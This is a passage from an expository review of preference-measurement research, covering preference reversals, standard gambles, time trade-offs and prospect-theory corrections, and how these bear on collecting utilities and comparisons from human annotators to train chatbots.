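| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, the students also marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the likely bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't, so the reversals weren't simply due to indifference.

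Random mistakes can't explain the results either. Suppose a share p of the students' true preferences favour the likely bet, and that students sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. To fit the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p works.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different information in the two tasks. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. That hardly matters for a 99% chance of $4, but it leaves the price of a 33% chance of $16 far too high. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 varied pairs, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the likely bet's, the more students priced the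 long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose strongly affected their choices but had no comparable effect on their prices.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had more practice with bets than students.

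### Incentives and the cause of reversals

Economists suspected that people would be more careful if their answers cost them money. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They paid some students a flat fee and let others play their bets for real money. To encourage honest prices, they had students sell a bet if a random offer met their stated price, and play it otherwise. The stated price didn't set the amount a student received, so in theory students did best by stating what the bet was worth to them.

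Among students who chose the likely bet, the reversal rate was 56% with the flat fee and 70% with real stakes. Incentives may not have made the inconsistency worse, because the students playing for real also chose the likely bet less often (36% of the time against 49%), so these reversals made up about the same share of all choices in both groups. Incentives clearly didn't remove the reversals. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether later reduced the rate by replacing individual pricing with markets in which several people traded, but an annotator working alone has no market to learn from.

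The random-offer procedure is guaranteed to reward honesty only if people maximise expected utility, so some economists blamed it for the reversals. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided this problem by using the prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play. Reversals were still common, at a little under half of all responses.

They also worked out where the reversals came from, by adding a sure sum of money as a third option to each pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. The person then chooses between each bet and $5 in cash. If they take the cash over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot, which they priced at $7. If they take the likely bet over the cash, they have underpriced it. If they prefer the long shot to the cash and the cash to the likely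 bet, their choices are circular. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, 6% from underpricing the likely bet alone, 18% from both and 10% from circular choices.

So most people's choices were consistent with one another, and the prices were the main problem. This is a reason for caution about using willingness to pay to measure the value of chatbot answers, because annotators who are asked for a dollar amount may give extra weight to whatever is already in dollars. For example, if bad advice would lead to a $500 tax penalty, annotators have a figure they could enter, but they have no such figure if the advice would end a friendship. No one seems to have tested this on chatbot answers.

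Collins and James argue that the type of response and randomness in people's choices together explain preference reversals. The two explanations are compatible, because changing the type of response can more easily reverse a weak preference.

### Gambles against time trade-offs

Health researchers find disagreements even between methods that don't ask for prices. Standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs for the same state of health. The usual explanation was that people care less about later years than earlier ones, which lowers time trade-off utilities. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, argued that this explanation is incomplete because people also depart from expected utility, which distorts the results of both methods.

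Suppose living with an illness has a true utility of 0.80, and the first seven of a person's next ten years account for 80% of the value of all ten. This person would accept seven healthy years in place of ten years with the illness, so the time trade-off gives 7/10, or 0.70.

In a standard gamble, the same person may treat life with the illness as their starting point. Perfect health is then a gain of 0.20 and death a loss of 0.80. If they are loss averse and give losses twice the weight of gains, they are indifferent when

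0.20p = 2 × 0.80 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.89. One person with one true utility has now supplied two numbers, 0.70 and 0.89, and neither is right.

People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are, so they ask for an even higher chance of perfect health, which further raises the utilities from the standard gamble. Loss aversion also raises those from the time trade-off, because people are reluctant to give up years of life. The time trade-off therefore has biases in both directions, while those in the standard gamble mostly push utilities up. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) found considerable loss aversion and probability weighting among 99 students, and correcting for these effects made the gap between the two methods disappear.

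Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, pooled earlier studies and found no support for the common view that rating scales give lower values than time trade-offs. They suggest that the biases in the time trade-off may largely cancel out. However, agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is accurate, and they acknowledge that rating scales may have biases nobody has identified.

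Rating scales and standard gambles can give utilities that are much further apart. *Comparison of the rating scale and the standard gamble* (1994) randomly assigned 40 people without gallstones to value gallstone treatments by one method or the other. Open surgery averaged 0.45 on the rating scale and 0.78 in the gamble, and keyhole surgery averaged 0.71 and 0.91. The benefit of keyhole over open surgery was 0.26 on the rating scale and 0.13 in the gamble. Shock-wave treatment, which breaks up the stones, scored higher than keyhole surgery on the rating scale (0.77 against 0.71) but slightly lower in the gamble (0.89 against 0.91). With about 20 people in each group, that change of order may be chance. The difference in the gaps matters more for training, because a model trained on the ratings would give the choice between operations twice as much weight as one trained on the gambles.

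### Gambles against other gambles

Two standard gambles can also give different utilities for the same health state. A chained gamble replaces perfect health or death with another state. If people maximise expected utility, it gives the same utility as a direct gamble. Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982) tested this in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* with 64 patients, who valued a set of health states first against perfect health and death, and then against other states. Changing the outcomes significantly altered the values, which Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues considered a major limitation of the method.

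Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, repeated the test in a simpler form, with 30 people at the London School of Economics and outcomes that differed only in years of healthy life. When the gamble was between 40 more years and immediate death, the median utility was 0.75 for ten years and 0.90 for twenty. These values determine what people should say when the bad outcome is ten more years instead of death. Someone with both median values should be indifferent between twenty years for certain and a gamble with a chance r of forty years and otherwise ten, when

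r + (1 − r) × 0.75 = 0.90

so r should be 0.60. If they ask for a 70% chance, the chained utility of twenty years is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 0.925.

Oliver found errors in this direction. Chained values were significantly higher in three of the four questions that replaced death with a milder outcome, but did not differ significantly in the three that changed only the best outcome. People seem to give the worse outcome of a gamble too much weight even when it is fairly good, which would fit loss aversion. Oliver cautions that the sample was small, and that when two values differ systematically, neither is necessarily right.

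The result matters for chatbots because valuing everyday answers requires the same kind of chained gambles, with an outcome such as a wasted working day in place of death. If annotators dislike the risk of a wasted day almost as much as a much worse risk, they will ask for too high a chance of the perfect answer, and the mediocre answer will seem closer to perfect than it should. A developer can check for this by valuing a few outcomes both ways before building a whole scale from chained gambles.

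Researchers can also fix the probability and ask for the certainty equivalent, the certain outcome that would be just as good as the gamble. Suppose someone says that 12 healthy years for certain are as good as a 50% chance of 40 healthy years and otherwise immediate death. This answer gives 12 years a utility of 0.50. If the researcher later asks what chance of 40 years would be as good as 12 years for certain, the answer should be 50%. If the person says 65% instead, the second answer gives 12 years a utility of 0.65.

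*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) reports four experiments that ran this check by asking the same people both questions, in either order, about gains and losses. These experiments and later studies show that asking for a probability generally gives higher utilities than asking for a certain outcome. A likely reason is that people see a fixed certain outcome as something they already have and could lose by gambling. When they have to name the certain outcome themselves, they have nothing definite to lose.

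The two versions therefore give different curves for the same person, so a developer can't treat replies to both as measurements on one scale. For chatbot answers, usually only the probability version is practical, because an annotator can't easily name an answer exactly as good as a gamble.

### The price of a healthy year

Governments use estimates of what people would pay for an additional year in full health when they decide which treatments to fund. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, estimated it with three procedures in a representative sample of 550 Dutch adults. Each participant first stated their current income, the income they would need to make ends meet and the income they would need to live comfortably without worries. They then said when the following pairs of lives would be equally good:

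- ten years on their current income, or fewer years on the comfortable income
- ten years on the income that just makes ends meet, or fewer years on their current income
- ten years in perfect health on their current income, or ten years in worse health on the comfortable income.

The calculation models the value of a life as its length times its quality times income raised to a power α. The replies determine α, which determines how much extra lifetime income would make up for losing a year. Small changes in the replies can change this amount a lot. Suppose someone in full health earns €2,000 a month, would be comfortable on €3,000, and has no preference for earlier years over later ones. If they would give up one year of ten for the higher income, a healthy year is worth €84,000 under this formula. If they would give up two, it is worth about €21,600.

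The procedures should give the same utilities if the model is right, but the estimates differed considerably. Participants were more willing to give up quality of life than years of life, and they appeared loss averse about both health and money. Loss aversion could explain part of the disagreement, because the first question exchanges a loss of life for a gain in income, while the second compares a loss of life with a loss of income. The estimates were also so skewed that the researchers had to remove the highest and lowest 5% to get plausible values.

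### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

The closest AI counterpart to these experiments compares ratings with rankings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write several answers to each of many instructions. They hired 26 online workers to judge the answers in 500 pairs. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each answer or pair, and the researchers combined the judgements of three. They then turned the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4 and two answers with the same rating tied.

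The two kinds of feedback led to different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs, its verdicts from the two tasks differed on 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Most of these disagreements involve a tie.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one method, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
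| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A tie in one method hardly contradicts a preference in the other. On a seven-point scale, an annotator may give two answers a 5 while slightly preferring one of them. Averaging and rounding ratings can create more ties, since 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6. Some ties in GPT-3.5's rankings are really inconsistent choices, because Bansal and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

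Opposite preferences are the true counterpart of a preference reversal, and their rate of 14.2% is much lower than 59.4%. But that rate is a share of all the human pairs, and only 41.5% of them had a clear winner by both ratings and rankings. The two methods disagreed on 34% of those, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. If ties count as verdicts too, kappa is about 0.11 for the humans and about 0.06 for GPT-3.5, barely better than chance.

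For the human data, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the method, because different people did the rating and the ranking. Even workers ranking the same pairs agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half when only one side called a tie. The experiment shows that a project could get quite different data by changing both its question and its workers, but not that one person would contradict themselves so often.

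GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of feedback itself, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but its answers are only weak evidence about human psychology. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so we shouldn't apply these rates to today's AI annotators.

The pairs also came from a single weak model and were often close in quality. The gap between the two ratings was larger when ratings and rankings agreed on a winner. This suggests that the methods are most likely to disagree when the choice matters little, though responses with similar ratings can still have different consequences.

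Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their judgments, and in one case the workers disagreed about a dense answer. Those who ranked the pair preferred it and found the other answer dull, while those who gave ratings marked it down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. According to the paper's abstract, however, dense answers tend to do better in ratings. The examples therefore support the idea that people notice different things in the two tasks, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did, but they don't establish which method favours density.

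In an additional test, workers rated the two answers side by side from 1 to 7. The order of these ratings differed from the order of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both orders came from ratings, so the difference between giving numbers and making choices can't fully explain the disagreement.

The choice of question also affected how people judged finished models. Bansal and colleagues built one system with GPT-3.5's ratings and another with its rankings, and compared both with a reference model. When people judged by ranking, the rankings system's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original Alpaca's, and the ratings system's was 5.3 points higher. When people judged by rating, the rankings system improved on Alpaca by 4.3 points and the ratings system by 5.0. The ratings system's 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much on its own, but the rankings system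 had a large lead only when people judged by ranking.

### Running a cross-check

An annotation project can separate the effect of the method from differences between people by having each annotator use both methods. The annotators rate a sample of single answers and, in another session, choose between the same answers in pairs. Half should rate first and half choose first. They should also repeat some items within each method, so the developer can estimate how often noise alone would lead someone to rate one answer higher but choose the other.

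Suppose an annotator picks the wrong answer in a pair with probability r when choosing, and puts the pair in the wrong order with probability s when rating. If the errors are independent, two choices about the same pair disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), and two sets of ratings with probability 2s(1 − s). A choice and a set of ratings disagree with probability

r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)

If r is 10% and s is 20%, the repeat tests show 18% disagreement for choices and 32% for ratings, and noise alone produces reversals on 26% of pairs. This is close to 25%, the average of the two repeat rates. The excess is always (r − s)², averaged over the pairs, so it is small unless one method is much noisier than the other. A developer can therefore use the average as a rough baseline without estimating r and s.

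Ties should be counted separately. Suppose the sample has 200 pairs and at least one method gives a tie for 40 of them. If 64 of the other 160 are reversed, the rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is clearly above 26%, so the method is changing the order of some answers. Including the ties in the denominator would lower the rate to 32% without making anyone more consistent. The repeat rates should exclude ties in the same way so that the comparison is fair.

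The developer should then look at which kinds of answers each method favors. If the longer answer wins on ratings and loses on choices in 50 of the 64 reversals, the two methods probably weight length differently. Random errors would split the reversals more evenly if the methods are about equally noisy. Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly found the influence of prizes and losses by checking which features of the bets went with each kind of answer.

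The tolerable reversal rate depends on the project. For a model that writes product descriptions, a rate a few points above the noise baseline probably does little harm, especially if the reversed pairs are close in quality. For medical advice, even one reversal between a safe answer and a dangerous one deserves investigation, however low the overall rate. It is best to set limits on both the overall rate and the severity of individual reversals before collecting the data, since almost any rate can seem acceptable afterwards.

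A low reversal rate is enough for a project that only needs rankings. A developer who needs utilities also has to compare the gaps between the outcomes' values. In the chest-pain case, a needless hospital trip valued at 0.95 in a gamble and 0.91 on a rating scale would keep its rank, but the threshold would rise from 6.7% to 11.4%.

Correlations can hide such differences, because two methods correlate perfectly if one is always 0.10 higher than the other. Health researchers often use Bland–Altman analysis instead, which measures the average difference between two methods and the range that contains most of the individual differences. Balázs systematically reviewed studies of this kind to see how well time trade-offs agree with other methods. A developer can run the same analysis on utilities from gambles and ratings, then recalculate the model's recommendations at both ends of the range.

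When the two methods conflict, the annotator may be able to say which answer they stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in their third experiment and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after the researchers explained how someone could take their money by selling them the long shot at their own high price, trading it for the likely bet they preferred, and buying that bet back at their lower price. Two refused to change anything. Since the interviewers pushed harder whenever a student resisted, the pressure may have influenced the new answers. An annotation project should show annotators both of their answers without suggesting which one to change.

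## Reducing and correcting bias

When two methods give different utilities for the same outcome, developers can change how annotators answer or adjust the answers afterwards. The easiest changes are clearer wording and a better screen, and developers can also train annotators. Adjustment works even on answers already collected, but it requires a theory of how they went wrong. Developers usually use prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk.

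### Loss aversion and probability weighting

The usual measure of loss aversion is λ, the weight a person gives a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain, where losses and gains are measured from the person's reference point. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 for money.

For probability weighting, which inflates small probabilities as well as shrinking large ones, Tversky and Kahneman used this function:

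w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, w(p) equals p and there is no distortion. Their estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, a 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.71, and a 10% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.17. Both distortions make a gamble at those odds look worse than it is, which pushes the stated utility up.

### Correcting a standard gamble

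The earlier example of a loss-averse person leads to a general formula. If life with an illness is the reference point and has a utility of U, winning the gamble is a gain of 1 − U, and losing it is a loss of U. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w+(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w−(1 − p) × U

Here w+ and w− are the weights for gains and losses. Solving for U gives the corrected utility:

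U = w+(p) / [w+(p) + λ × w−(1 − p)]

If λ is 1 and there is no probability weighting, this is just p, as in the ordinary standard gamble. With the 1992 estimates, a stated 0.90 becomes

0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65

For a given person, a higher stated p always produces a higher U, so the correction keeps their answers in the same order but can greatly change the gaps between them. Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain case gave all four utilities in standard gambles. The table shows these utilities corrected with the 1992 estimates, and then with the median figures from a group of Dutch students (λ = 2, with γ at 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses).

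| | As stated | 1992 estimates | Students' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, heart attack | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Waiting, heart attack | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hospital, reflux | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Waiting, reflux | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Threshold for sending someone to hospital | 6.7% | 32% | 18% |

The correction makes a needless trip to hospital look much worse, because the formula changes utilities most near the top of the scale. A user with a 10% chance of a heart attack should go to hospital according to the doctor's stated utilities, but should wait according to either corrected set. The correction would be dangerous if the doctor's original answers were accurate.

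### Choosing the wrong reference point

The formula assumes that people take the certain outcome as their reference point. Some earlier research supports this, but Lipman and colleagues cite other work in which people in a standard gamble may have used perfect health instead. For them, life with the illness is already a loss of 1 − U, and death is a loss of 1. Since every outcome short of perfect health is a loss, λ cancels out and the correct formula is

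U = 1 − w−(1 − p)

With the 1992 estimates, a stated 0.90 now becomes 0.83 instead of 0.65. A developer who assumed the wrong reference point would calculate the illness's shortfall from perfect health as 0.35 instead of 0.17, about twice what it should be.

An annotator's reference point is even harder to guess when they are judging a chatbot's advice to a stranger. The annotator might compare each outcome with the user's present pain, with the best possible reply, or with what would have happened if the user had never asked.

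### The test on 99 students

The student figures come from the 2019 experiment in which correction closed the gap between standard gambles and time trade-offs. Each of the 99 students spent about 55 minutes at a computer, with an instructor present. They imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and used both methods to value three states of health. Lipman and colleagues also measured each student's own loss aversion and probability weighting instead of assuming average values for everyone. Two students refused to give up any years of life, which left 97, of whom 72% were loss averse.

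The time trade-off needs its own correction. If x healthy years are as good as t years with an illness, the person has given up t − x years, and this loss counts λ times:

U = x / [x + λ(t − x)]

With a λ of 2, if someone finds eight healthy years as good as ten impaired ones, the impaired health gets a utility of 0.67 instead of 0.80. This version assumes that every year matters equally. The experiment also measured how the value of extra years changed for each student and corrected for that.

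| State of health | Time trade-off, before | Standard gamble, before | Time trade-off, after | Standard gamble, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight pain and slight problems with usual activities | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Severe pain and problems in three other areas | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

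Correction reduced the gaps from 0.09–0.13 to 0.01–0.04, and they were no longer statistically significant. Twenty-nine of the students gave a better state a lower value than a plainly worse one, but excluding these students did not change the main results.

How the researchers represented each student's biases mattered more. The gap closed when they used the measured answers directly. When they fitted standard curves, including the weighting function above, to those answers, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained, and for two of the three states the gap was slightly larger than before correction. A developer who puts published values of γ into the formula is using the fitted-curve method, which failed this test.

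### Agreement and truth

The corrected methods could match perfectly and still give wrong values, because both formulas use the same λ and an error in λ pushes both sets of values in the same direction. If λ were extremely large, both methods would give values near 0 for every state short of perfect health, so they would agree almost perfectly even though those values were false.

The corrected values also look low. Slight problems with walking and usual activities have a utility of 0.876 in the official Dutch values. In the students' time trade-offs, the same state had a utility of 0.665 before correction and 0.492 after it, which would mean that these slight problems remove about half the value of a healthy life. The comparison is imperfect, because the students were young and healthy and the official values were not corrected for loss aversion. But it is the best one available, and the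 correction moved the students' values further from the official ones, so it needs more support than agreement between two methods.

A stronger test would be to use a person's corrected utilities, λ and probability weights to predict their answers to gambles that weren't used in the correction.

### The test on the general public

*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) extended the method to 150 members of the Dutch public and to states worse than death. The interviews took about an hour, mostly by video, and included three questions that measured λ. In the paper's example, a person values an even chance of gaining five years of life or losing three the same as no change. They also value a sure gain of two years the same as an even chance of gaining five years or nothing, and a sure loss of one year the same as an even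 chance of losing three years or nothing. Losing one year therefore matters as much to this person as gaining two, so λ is 2.

The median λ in the study was again about 2. People disagreed about whether near or distant years mattered more, but these differences roughly cancelled out, and loss aversion accounted for all of the average fall in utilities.

The choice of reference point made a large difference to the corrected utilities of states worse than death. Someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten terrible ones gives the terrible state a utility of −0.4. If their reference point is the twenty-year life, loss aversion cancels out and the utility stays at −0.4. If it is ten healthy years, the four years they give up count double when λ is 2, and the utility falls to −0.8. For the worst state in the study, the average was −0.68 before correction, −0.94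 with the twenty-year reference point and −3.41 with the ten-year one. A few people with very high values of λ can strongly affect this average, and nobody knows which reference point people used.

The interviewees then saw the utility each of their answers implied and could change it. For five of the six states, more people lowered the value than raised it, and most changes went in the direction the correction predicted. This is some evidence that people recognise the bias themselves, but their changes were small. People's revisions lowered the value of one fairly mild state from 0.80 to 0.76, while the researchers' corrections lowered it to 0.70 or 0.67. The formula may overcorrect, or people may have stayed too close to the number they were shown. Lipman and colleagues leave this open, and mention doubts about whether true utilities exist.

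Few developers could spend an hour measuring each annotator's biases, so they would probably use an average λ. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, tested whether λ differs between health states. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life multiplied by its utility.) Across 104 students, the median λ was close to 2 for all four states. Individual students' estimates varied much more, and 37% of students changed category between states, such as from loss averse to gain seeking. Each student's highest and lowest estimates were typically about 5 apart. Ignoring probability weighting, a stated utility of 0.90 is corrected to 0.60 if λ is 6 but doesn't change if λ is 1. An average λ may therefore suit the average answer of a large group, but it can badly distort a single annotator's utilities.

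### Preferences or mistakes

Correcting a pattern in annotators' utilities is justified only if the pattern is a mistake. Some people may decide, after careful thought, that losing health matters more to them than gaining it. Correcting their utilities for loss aversion would replace their values with the developer's.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) argues that loss aversion and probability weighting are largely mistakes, and that risk is not their main cause. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. For example, 90 boxes might hold $25 each and the other 10 nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, which in this example was $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation was an error.

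People nevertheless undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, as they did with lotteries. Across eight tasks with gains or losses, this pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong, although people who chose sensibly could not lose money. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payoff (correlation 0.68). Oprea concludes that people use rough shortcuts because both tasks are hard to evaluate, and that the results are weak evidence of how people feel about risk. In a follow-up with university students and stakes five times as high, the 97% and 80% figures fell to 82% and 54%.

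Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed confusing instructions. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The others mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that this conclusion depends on using the median. Among people with no comprehension errors, the average mirror value still differed from the correct one in the predicted direction, and about three quarters of valuation errors went that way. The questions were also meant to teach people the rules, so an early mistake did not prove that someone was still confused when the tasks began.

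Both sides can be right about these data, because a typical careful participant valued the mirrors correctly while a minority made errors large enough to move the average. But the average can't show whether those errors came from a systematic shortcut or from carelessness. Someone who picked random values between $0 and $25 would produce the same pattern, usually undervaluing a sure $22.50 and overvaluing a sure $2.50.

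A larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics on this point. Its experiments involved more than 4,000 people and included risk-free tasks that resembled gambles. They covered two other well-known patterns in risky choice, including reluctance to take even small risks. Both patterns were strong in the gambles but much weaker in the risk-free tasks once people understood that no risk was involved. The study also tested whether low confidence reveals mistakes. People often reported low confidence because they were unsure how a gamble would turn out or because the options seemed about equally good. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an annotator's least confident answers are the ones that need correcting.

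In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people make similar errors when no risk is involved, but argues that if these patterns are irrational, researchers can use prospect theory to identify what to remove from people's stated preferences. Kahneman and Tversky called the consequences of these patterns "normatively unacceptable" in 1979 and traced the patterns to general features of perception.

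This is a good reply to the claim that complexity refutes prospect theory, but it doesn't make the correction formula reliable. The formula works only if λ and the probability weights are stable enough to measure in one task and correct for in another. In Oprea's experiments, changing how people stated their values had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. If an annotator's apparent loss aversion comes partly from the format of the question, a λ measured with gambles over years of life may be wrong for gambles over chatbot answers.

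The dispute gives developers a reason to fix confusing questions before correcting answers. The high rate of comprehension errors is worrying for annotation because most of Oprea's participants, like annotators, were working online without an interviewer. Corrections are still useful for checking how much a possible bias matters. In the chest-pain case, all three thresholds imply that a user with a 50% chance of a heart attack should go to hospital and one with a 3% chance should wait. At 10% the advice depends on the correction, so the developer should ask the doctor about that case directly.

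### Training annotators to answer differently

A developer can also try to get people to answer the way the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People saw two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

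An algorithm can interpret people's choice between two paths in at least two ways. It may assume that they prefer the path that has earned more points so far, or the one with fewer bad decisions. These assumptions can conflict, since a vehicle may pick up a coin while driving away from its destination. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption may learn that collecting coins matters more than reaching the destination.

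Showing people the points earned, or the points lost through bad decisions, moved their choices towards the matching assumption. This isn't practical in real annotation, because the developer is trying to find out what people value and has no points to show them. The researchers therefore tried two other approaches.

In the first, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. Both kinds of training clearly changed people's choices, with ten people in each group. But a better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. When people learned to count points, the algorithm inferred a worse reward function from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in that interpretation, under which different rewards can explain the same choices.

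The training also had to work in a new setting, because a developer can't teach annotators the correct values for the task they are about to judge. The researchers trained people on the delivery game and then gave them a spaceship game with different rewards. People who had learned to count points kept doing so in the new game, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not become measurably more likely to do so. The training may have tired them, since they reported more difficulty concentrating, and untrained people already tended to judge decisions. The reward functions learned from their choices still improved, which suggests the training had some effect.

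The second approach changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". With nine people per group, only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was small. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path was likely to lead, but it significantly increased their attention to the quality of the decisions instead.

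Rewording takes little enough effort to be worth testing, but these groups were tiny and the games had known scores. In most chatbot training, annotators judge one reply at a time, so the two interpretations are mostly the same. The difference should matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. For utilities, similar training might teach annotators to picture a 90% chance as 90 users in 100, or to imagine each outcome without treating one as the user's starting point. The developer would have to check that this reduced confusion without telling annotators what to value. If the training teaches them that a needless hospital trip is trivial, their answers will be consistent but only repeat the developer's opinion.

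### Varying the assumed rationality

Some biased answers will remain after any training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the answers as they are but give the suspicious ones less influence. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A high β means that annotators reliably choose the answer with the higher score. If β is 0, they choose at random and the comparison tells the reward model nothing. Developers usually use one β for every comparison, but Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

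β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The developer chooses θ, the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k, which controls how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, for example, a comparison with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. If the two answers in each comparison start with equal scores, the second comparison affects those scores only about one fiftieth as much as the first.

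The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, each with a correct answer and a biased one. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with any fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Lowering β equally for every comparison didn't help, because the biased choices still outnumbered the correct ones. With a separate β for each comparison, the model was correct 67.6% of the time.

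This result depends heavily on how well the judge detects each bias. For biases it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but for those it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy barely improved. In effect, the judge picked out the correct quarter of the data. That is useful if a judge can recognise a bias that the model being trained would otherwise copy, but the simulated annotators' errors were unusually easy to define. Real annotators may be biased in ways that no judge has learned to recognise, and many of the questions they are asked have no correct answer.

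The method also can't determine whether a stated utility of 0.90 should have been 0.83 or 0.65. It can only reduce the influence of the comparison. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI system overrides explicit feedback, but defend doing so for errors that psychologists have studied for decades. Their defence is strong for mistakes in probability, such as thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. It is much weaker for loss aversion, because a judge that treats every cautious choice as biased would also discount annotators who have thought about the risk and still prefer caution. When loss aversion is suspected, a developer could return the question to the annotator, explain the suspected bias, and reduce the comparison's weight only if the annotator agrees that the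 first answer was a mistake.

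## Combining numbers from different annotators

A developer who trains one model on several people's utilities has to combine them. But each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so a 0.80 from one annotator may not mean the same as a 0.80 from another, even if both are unbiased and perfectly consistent. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) points out that, given only their utilities, it is meaningless to say that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka does to Bob. Averaging two people's utilities always assumes some comparison of this kind.

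### Two annotators and three answers

Suppose Ana and Ben score three answers to the same question from 0 to 100. They also score two reference answers, one they both consider the worst possible and one they both consider the best.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Worst reference | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 55 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 50 | 56 | 60 | 45 | 65 |

Ana likes A best and Ben likes C best. The developer could average their raw scores, or standardise them first using each annotator's own average and standard deviation for the three answers. The developer could also rescale each annotator's scores so that the worst reference is at 0 and the best at 1, which turns Ben's 60 into (60 − 45)/(65 − 45), or 0.75.

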